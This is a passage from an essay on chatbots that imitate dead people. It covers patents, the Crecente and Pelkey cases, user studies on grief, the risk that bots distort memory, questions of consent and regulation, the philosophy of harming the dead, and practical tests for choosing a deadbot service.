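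Microsoft and Meta have both patented versions of the idea. Microsoft received a US patent in December 2020 for building a chatbot of a specific person from their images, voice recordings, posts and messages. Tim O'Brien, a Microsoft manager, said the company had no plan to build it and agreed that the idea was disturbing. Meta's patent, from December 2025, describes a language model that keeps a user's account active while they are away, including after their death. It could comment on friends' posts and answer their messages. Meta has said it has no plans to go ahead with this.

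A company can patent an invention just to stop others from using it, so neither patent is evidence that a product is coming. If Meta ever changed its mind and built the bot, it would already hold the messages that a startup has to ask for. The dead person's friends would receive the bot's comments without asking for them.

### Three deadbots and who agreed to them

Jennifer Crecente was 18 when her former boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006. In October 2024, her father, Drew, got a Google alert for her name. Someone had used her name and yearbook photo to make a chatbot on Character.AI, the service whose later bankruptcy put its users' chats up for sale. The bot's profile described her as a video game journalist, perhaps because its creator confused her with her uncle, who is one. Users had started at least 69 chats with it. After the family complained, the company removed the bot for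 breaking its rule against impersonation.

Neither Jennifer nor anyone in her family had agreed to the bot, and her father learned of it by accident. It used almost none of her data, so somebody could still have made it from a name and a photo if her family had erased every message she ever wrote.

Christopher Pelkey's family made the second deadbot themselves. A jury convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for shooting Pelkey, an Army veteran, in a road rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister Stacey Wales played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother spoke words she had written. The video was a recorded performance, not a chatbot, and it opened with a statement that AI had recreated him. It was a small part of the hearing. Nearly 50 people had sent written statements and ten spoke, according to *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*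 (Martinson, 2025).

The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and called its "obvious forgiveness" genuine. He then imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years, which was more than the prosecutors had asked for. On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, explains that the court accepted the real footage of Pelkey but not the artificial part, because it presented his sister's imagined statements as his own. The video began with a disclaimer, but the judges wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence*, 2026).

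The appeal judges couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, and it isn't obvious even whether it made it longer or shorter. A forgiving victim might have led to a shorter sentence, but he might also have made the loss feel greater.

Wales discussed the case at Harvard on 27 October 2026. She said she wanted the judge to see her brother as a person, not just as a body in autopsy photos. She wanted the maximum sentence herself, but said she kept her anger out of the script and left out anything she wasn't sure her brother would say. For that reason, she said, she didn't make the avatar forgive Horcasitas or ask for a particular sentence.

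But the script included the line "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives", and Lang took it as forgiveness. He therefore credited Pelkey with a decision that even the scriptwriter says she couldn't vouch for. This happened even though she knew Pelkey well, chose her words carefully and disclosed that the video was artificial. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist on the same panel, objected to scripting anyone's words, however sure the writer is, because "Nobody is ever completely predictable."

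Wales defends the video as a way to convey a whole life in a two-hour hearing. She told Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that courts also took years to accept photographs. At the new hearing, before the same judge, she is prepared to read the words aloud herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she said. The delivery method matters more than she suggests, because a judge who hears Wales read the words will know they are her view of her brother.

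Wales has given her family better evidence of her wishes than she had of her brother's. Making the avatar also led her to think about her own death. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* (2025) reports that she recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing, in case her family ever needs her voice.

The third deadbot had only one user, a 24-year-old woman in Li and Lan's study who had used Doubao for six months to imitate her grandmother. She felt guilty for having thought, before her grandmother died, that death might be better for her grandmother than more suffering. When she missed her grandmother, she called the AI version. "It felt like she was forgiving me," she said, adding that she knew it wasn't real but felt better. Once, the bot wrote that it wanted to hug her, then apologised that it could only do so "in emptiness". She was very moved and apologised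 in return.

Li and Lan don't report whether the grandmother had agreed to this. Her bot and Pelkey's likeness both seemed to offer forgiveness that the dead person had never given. Inventing forgiveness can be harmless in a private conversation but serious in court. The granddaughter knew it came from a bot and drew comfort from it, while the judge treated it as information about Pelkey in a decision about another man's liberty.

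### What users report

Manning and colleagues, at the University of Colorado Boulder, invited 16 people aged 22 to 50 to chat with two chatbots based on someone they had lost. One wrote in the first person as the dead person, and the other described them in the third person, like a family archivist. Each chat took about 20 minutes, and the researchers varied the order. A researcher passed the messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited the replies, which took 60 to 90 seconds to arrive.

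Participants generally found the first-person bot more compelling. One man said it felt like talking to his grandfather, and a woman said it gave her the closure she needed. Another woman found it "almost too real" and preferred the third person. But people often ignored the difference. Several began addressing the third-person archivist as "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself, so a company can't assume that careful wording will stop users from treating a bot as their relative.

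Accuracy mattered less to participants than tone. One man's bot got his stepfather's background right but opened with a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and he couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman whose grandmother used to talk at her without listening found the archivist more lifelike because it also spoke in monologues.

The most important detail for anyone trying to prevent a deadbot is that these bots had very little data. The researchers gave them only what each participant wrote in a short survey and said at the start of the session, with no archive of messages. A relative's memories were enough to produce something that felt like the person. Limiting your records can therefore make a deadbot less accurate without making it less convincing to someone who wants to believe in it.

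Li and Lan's 26 participants had used their bots for longer, at least a month each. Half had used them for six months or less, and two for two years. The interviews lasted from 40 minutes to an hour. Most participants said the bot gave them emotional relief, partly because it was always available and never told them to move on. One had confided in a friend about her grandfather, and the friend said only that what's done is done. Another called her bot a crutch that could hold her up for a moment.

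These users chose which memories to enter and left out family secrets. They corrected replies that sounded wrong, and one man excused his bot's poor memory by reasoning that his uncle had been old. They also worried about depending on the bot. One man was afraid to treat the bot as his friend because being reminded that it was only an AI would hurt him again.

Both studies are useful accounts of what a deadbot is like to use, but they can't show whether using one does harm over years. The Boulder participants had a single session. Li and Lan recruited through online groups where people discuss digital mourning, and accepted only people who had kept using a bot for at least a month, which excluded anyone who felt worse and stopped after a week. Neither study had a comparison group, and most people's grief eases with time whether or not they talk to a chatbot.

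The samples are also too small to detect an uncommon harm. Suppose deadbots cause lasting damage to one user in 20. A random group of 26 users would include nobody who was harmed about 26% of the time, and a group of 16 would include nobody harmed about 44% of the time. Even if all 26 had been unharmed, the true rate of harm could still have been as high as 11%.

Ten of the 16 participants in Boulder and 13 of the 26 in China chose a grandparent who had died, and nobody in either study chose a child, husband or wife. The death of a child or partner is more likely to lead to prolonged grief disorder, in which intense grief persists and disrupts a person's life. American psychiatrists diagnose it in adults only when at least a year has passed since the death. The studies therefore include almost none of the people most likely to be harmed by a deadbot, who may also be the most tempted to use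 one.

Surveys reach more people, but most of their respondents have never tried what the questions are about. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the British think tank Theos, 14% of adults thought they would find comfort in a digital version of someone they had lost. That is close to the 17% in the survey about Catherine who would have agreed to the android if they had been her parents. Manning and colleagues cite two surveys from 2025 on the reasons behind people's views. In one, older people were more likely to object on ethical grounds. In the other, the main attractions were emotional support, relief from bad feelings and escapism.

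### Comfort and false memories

People who defend deadbots often rely on the theory of continuing bonds, which Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman set out in 1996. The theory holds that many healthy mourners keep up a relationship with the dead, whereas an older view held that mourners recover by detaching themselves. Mourners might visit a grave, ask themselves what their mother would have said, or talk to her photograph. A deadbot could be another way to keep up the relationship, with the advantage that it can reply.

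The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward thinks the problem lies in the chatbots' answers. In a November 2026 paper, Ward calls the harm "mnemonic distortion". The bot invents something about the dead person, and the user absorbs it into their memory of that person. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out the argument. A language model presents what the person said, what it has inferred and what it has made up in the same voice, without marking which is which. The parts the user recognises make the rest believable. A photograph is safer for memory because it adds no new claims about the person.

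One of Li and Lan's participants showed her AI grandmother an old photo, and the bot replied that it had been windy that day and that she had wrapped her scarf around her grandmother's neck instead of wearing it. She didn't know whether she had forgotten this or the bot had made it up, and she could no longer ask her grandmother. The bot couldn't have had this detail unless she had provided it.

A defender of deadbots can reply that human memory is unreliable too. We imagine what a dead father would have thought of the news, and a brother's version of a childhood holiday gradually replaces our own. Ward accepts this but argues that users of a deadbot don't write what it invents and can't easily check it. When we imagine a father's opinion, we usually know we are imagining it. Users who want only closeness, not information, face the same problem because the bot still produces new claims about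 the person.

Some experimental evidence supports Ward. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American study in which a chatbot slipped small errors into conversations. Users formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information. But the researchers planted those errors on purpose, and a few details are easier to disturb than a picture of someone built up over thirty years. Nobody has measured how much a deadbot changes what people believe about their own dead.

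Interviews will also tend to miss the effect, because a user who completely accepts such a story, unlike the woman with the scarf, has no doubt to report. The worst cases would therefore look like the bot working well. Another participant said that chatting had deepened vague memories of her grandmother, and there is no way to know how many of the new details were true.

Some users may not mind. One woman let herself forget how stern her father had been because she didn't want him to "become like that". Mourners have long idealised the dead, and a gentler father may be easier to live with. But her children may one day learn about their grandfather from her, and they would get the gentler version without having chosen it.

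Ward concludes that most current deadbot designs invite distortion of memory, but not that all deadbots must distort it. A better design could quote the person's real words, mark everything else as invented and indicate when it lacks an answer. It's uncertain how well this would work. The Boulder participants disregarded the third-person framing, and the judge in Arizona heard forgiveness from a likeness that had introduced itself as artificial, so leaving out invented material is likely to work better than labelling it.

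### Unwanted contact and paid advice

The Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska argued in 2024 that a deadbot needs the agreement of both the person it imitates and the person it talks to, which they call mutual consent. In one of their invented cases, an elderly father secretly pays for a 20-year subscription so that a bot can keep his children company. After the funeral, messages start to arrive in his voice. One child ignores them but keeps getting more. The other talks to the bot and comes to find the conversations exhausting, but can't switch it off because the contract was with the father.

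This father consented fully, and defenders value this kind of continuing bond, but he imposed it on people who were grieving. They could block the messages, but that is hard to do to your father a month after his death. A simple rule would prevent most of this: the bot should contact only people who have asked to hear from it. Meta's patented idea of sending comments and messages to a dead user's friends would break that rule unless each friend opted in first.

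Requiring the dead person's consent is harder, because almost everyone who died before about 2020 had never heard of deadbots. A strict rule would exclude nearly all the bots in the two studies. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest that a service could at least ask customers whether they had ever discussed how the dead person wanted to be remembered with that person. The question wouldn't stop a determined relative, but it might give pause to one who had never thought about it.

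In another of their cases, a woman makes a bot of her grandmother on a free trial. When the trial ends, the bot starts to recommend a food delivery service in her grandmother's voice. The advertisement benefits from the woman's trust in her grandmother. The company would also know when she was lonely, because she would have told the bot.

Charging a subscription removes the need for adverts, but the company earns money for as long as the customer can't let go, and cancelling may feel like a second bereavement. A service with a fixed price and a fixed end, such as Project December with its hundred exchanges, has less reason to prolong anyone's grief.

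### Whether to ban or prescribe them

The philosopher Nora Freya Lindemann proposed in 2022 that regulators treat deadbots as medical devices. A company would have to show that its deadbot was safe and effective before therapists could use it to treat prolonged grief. This would produce the long-term studies that are missing, and mourners would no longer be using untested products.

Others object that grief usually isn't an illness. Most people who want to hear their grandmother's voice again don't need a doctor, and a prescription would make an ordinary wish look like a symptom. Requiring proof before anyone can sell a deadbot might also mean nobody gathers it, because trials are expensive and the companies are small.

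A complete ban would protect people who never consented and users who can't judge the risk to themselves. However, a ban on deadbot services wouldn't cover the 17 people in Li and Lan's study who used Doubao, a general chatbot, unless all such chatbots also refused to imitate dead relatives. Users could easily get around that refusal by not mentioning that the person was dead. A ban would probably drive out companies that obtain consent and have therapists on call, while improvised bots remained.

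The case for narrower limits is stronger. Children may not understand that the parent on the screen isn't coming back. In a third case from Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, a dying mother leaves a bot for her eight-year-old son, and the bot starts writing as if the two will soon meet in person. Restricting these services to adults, banning adverts and forbidding uninvited messages would prevent some of the clearest harms without taking the bot away from the woman who felt forgiven. China's draft ban for elderly users is cruder, because it treats all elderly people as equally vulnerable.

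Li and Lan ask mental health professionals to develop ways of spotting users who can't disengage, who avoid facing the death or who depend on the bot emotionally. Friends can watch for the same signs. Many of the Boulder participants thought the bots were mostly a danger to other people, such as a brother who might never stop asking the bot why his grandmother had left him. They may have been right, but people often misjudge whether they are at risk themselves.

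### Whether the dead can be wronged

So far the harms have fallen on the living. Whether a deadbot can also harm the person it imitates depends on an old argument from Epicurus, who held that death is nothing to us because it is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. If he was right, nothing we do to Ines's likeness after her death can be bad for her.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, the things they have a stake in. Some interests concern events the person may never learn about. A woman who spends her life building a reputation for honesty has an interest in keeping it, and a lie can damage that reputation after her death as well as before it.

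George Pitcher argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the person harmed by an event after death is the living person, as she was before she died. Feinberg adopted this view. Pitcher denied that it requires later events to change the past. Suppose a man dies in 2020 and his first great-grandchild is born in 2080. The birth makes it true that he was somebody's great-grandfather, without causing anything to happen to him. In the same way, a deadbot made in 2050 could make it true that Ines, in 2026, cared about something that was going to be defeated.

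Critics reply that this makes the claim true but unimportant, because neither the great-grandfather's life nor Ines's went any differently for the person living it. In 2012, James Stacey Taylor gave this sort of reason for concluding that the dead can't be harmed. Joan Callahan argued in 1987 that people who feel sorry for the dead are really responding to the living person they remember, or to values such as honesty that they would want to defend anyway.

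Much depends on whether something can be bad for you if you never feel it. Thomas Nagel used the example of a man whose friends despise and betray him behind his back but are polite to his face. Most people think this makes his life worse, even if he dies happy. Anyone who agrees accepts that a person can be harmed without any effect on their experience, and will find it hard to explain why such harms must stop at death. A critic can reply that the betrayed man, unlike the dead, exists at the time and could have found out. Pitcher's view seems better, though the objection has some merit.

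People who deny that the dead can be wronged can still support respecting their wishes. Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that living people have good reason to support practices such as carrying out wills, because they want others to respect their own wishes after they die. This argument justifies a public rule against simulating people who refused, but it works less well for secret promises. Suppose Ines told only Tomás that she didn't want a copy, and he promised not to make one. If he breaks that promise and nobody else ever knows, he can't weaken anyone's confidence in wills, but on Pitcher's view he still wrongs her.

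You can also wrong someone without harming them. Someone who breaks into your house and leaves everything as it was has wronged you, even if you are no worse off. Breaking a promise to a dying mother may likewise wrong her without harming her, so one can doubt that the dead are harmed and still think that Tomás owes his mother something.

Using Ines's data does not by itself wrong her. She left Tomás her letters, and he does nothing wrong by rereading them or quoting them at a family dinner. He would wrong her if he got hold of something she meant to keep from him, such as her chats with a therapist, and used it, whether or not he made a bot with it.

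Misrepresentation is a separate wrong. Jennifer Crecente's bot used almost none of her data but gave strangers a false picture of her. Pelkey's likeness led a judge to believe something about him that his sister couldn't confirm. The wrong is greater when more people believe the false picture and act on it, so it is slight when a bot is private and its user doesn't believe it. Consent doesn't remove the wrong, because agreeing to a faithful copy doesn't mean agreeing to whatever the program makes up.

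Suppose instead that Tomás's bot were perfectly accurate, used only letters that Ines gave him and never spoke to anyone else. Nothing would be stolen or false, but Ines had refused. If the bot still seems wrong, the reason is that Tomás overruled her on something that was hers to decide. Better technology and cleaner data could resolve the other objections but not this one, so an explicit refusal is worth including in the instructions a person leaves.

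Jennifer Crecente couldn't have refused, because she died years before anyone could have asked her. Pitcher would judge the case by the interests she had while alive, and it is a fair guess that an 18-year-old wouldn't have wanted strangers chatting to an invented version of her. Many other people who died without leaving a view might or might not have objected. Her father's complaint doesn't depend on what she would have wanted, since he is alive and the chatbot hurt him.

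### Tests for a service

A service that takes consent seriously will want evidence that the person it is going to imitate agreed. A recording or signed statement should cover simulation specifically, because recording stories for one's grandchildren doesn't mean agreeing to let a program make up new ones. Ticking a box to confirm that you are the next of kin proves neither the relationship nor the dead person's consent. The people who will receive messages should also have to opt in.

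A deadbot company should ask for little data. The Boulder bots ran on a short description, so a company that wants a whole mailbox needs to explain what it gains from the extra data, especially since other people will have written much of it. Customers should also check what happens to their own messages, because a mourner may confess things to a deadbot that they have told nobody else.

The bot should distinguish the person's recorded words from generated ones every time, not just in a notice at the start. The company should also forbid customers to present generated words to others as the person's own. Before uploading anything private, you can test whether the bot invents memories by describing a made-up person and asking about an event you never mentioned, such as their thirtieth birthday. The bot should answer that it doesn't know. If it makes up a story, it will also make up stories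 about a real person, such as your mother.

Before a customer starts, the company should explain how to stop. People should be able to pause the bot for a month or end it for good, without messages in the dead person's voice asking them to stay. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest a kind of digital funeral, which may suit families who would find a delete button brutal. If the person who ordered the bot has died or lost interest, a named relative should be able to retire it. Customers may want to ask what the company would do if relatives disagreed about keeping the bot, since few companies will have thought about this.

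Finally, the company may close while its customers are still grieving. StoryFile, which records video interviews that relatives can question later, filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States in 2024, owing about $4.5 million. It said it was setting up a system to let families keep their material if it closed. A good contract commits the company from the start to returning the recordings in an ordinary format and deleting the voice clone if it closes.
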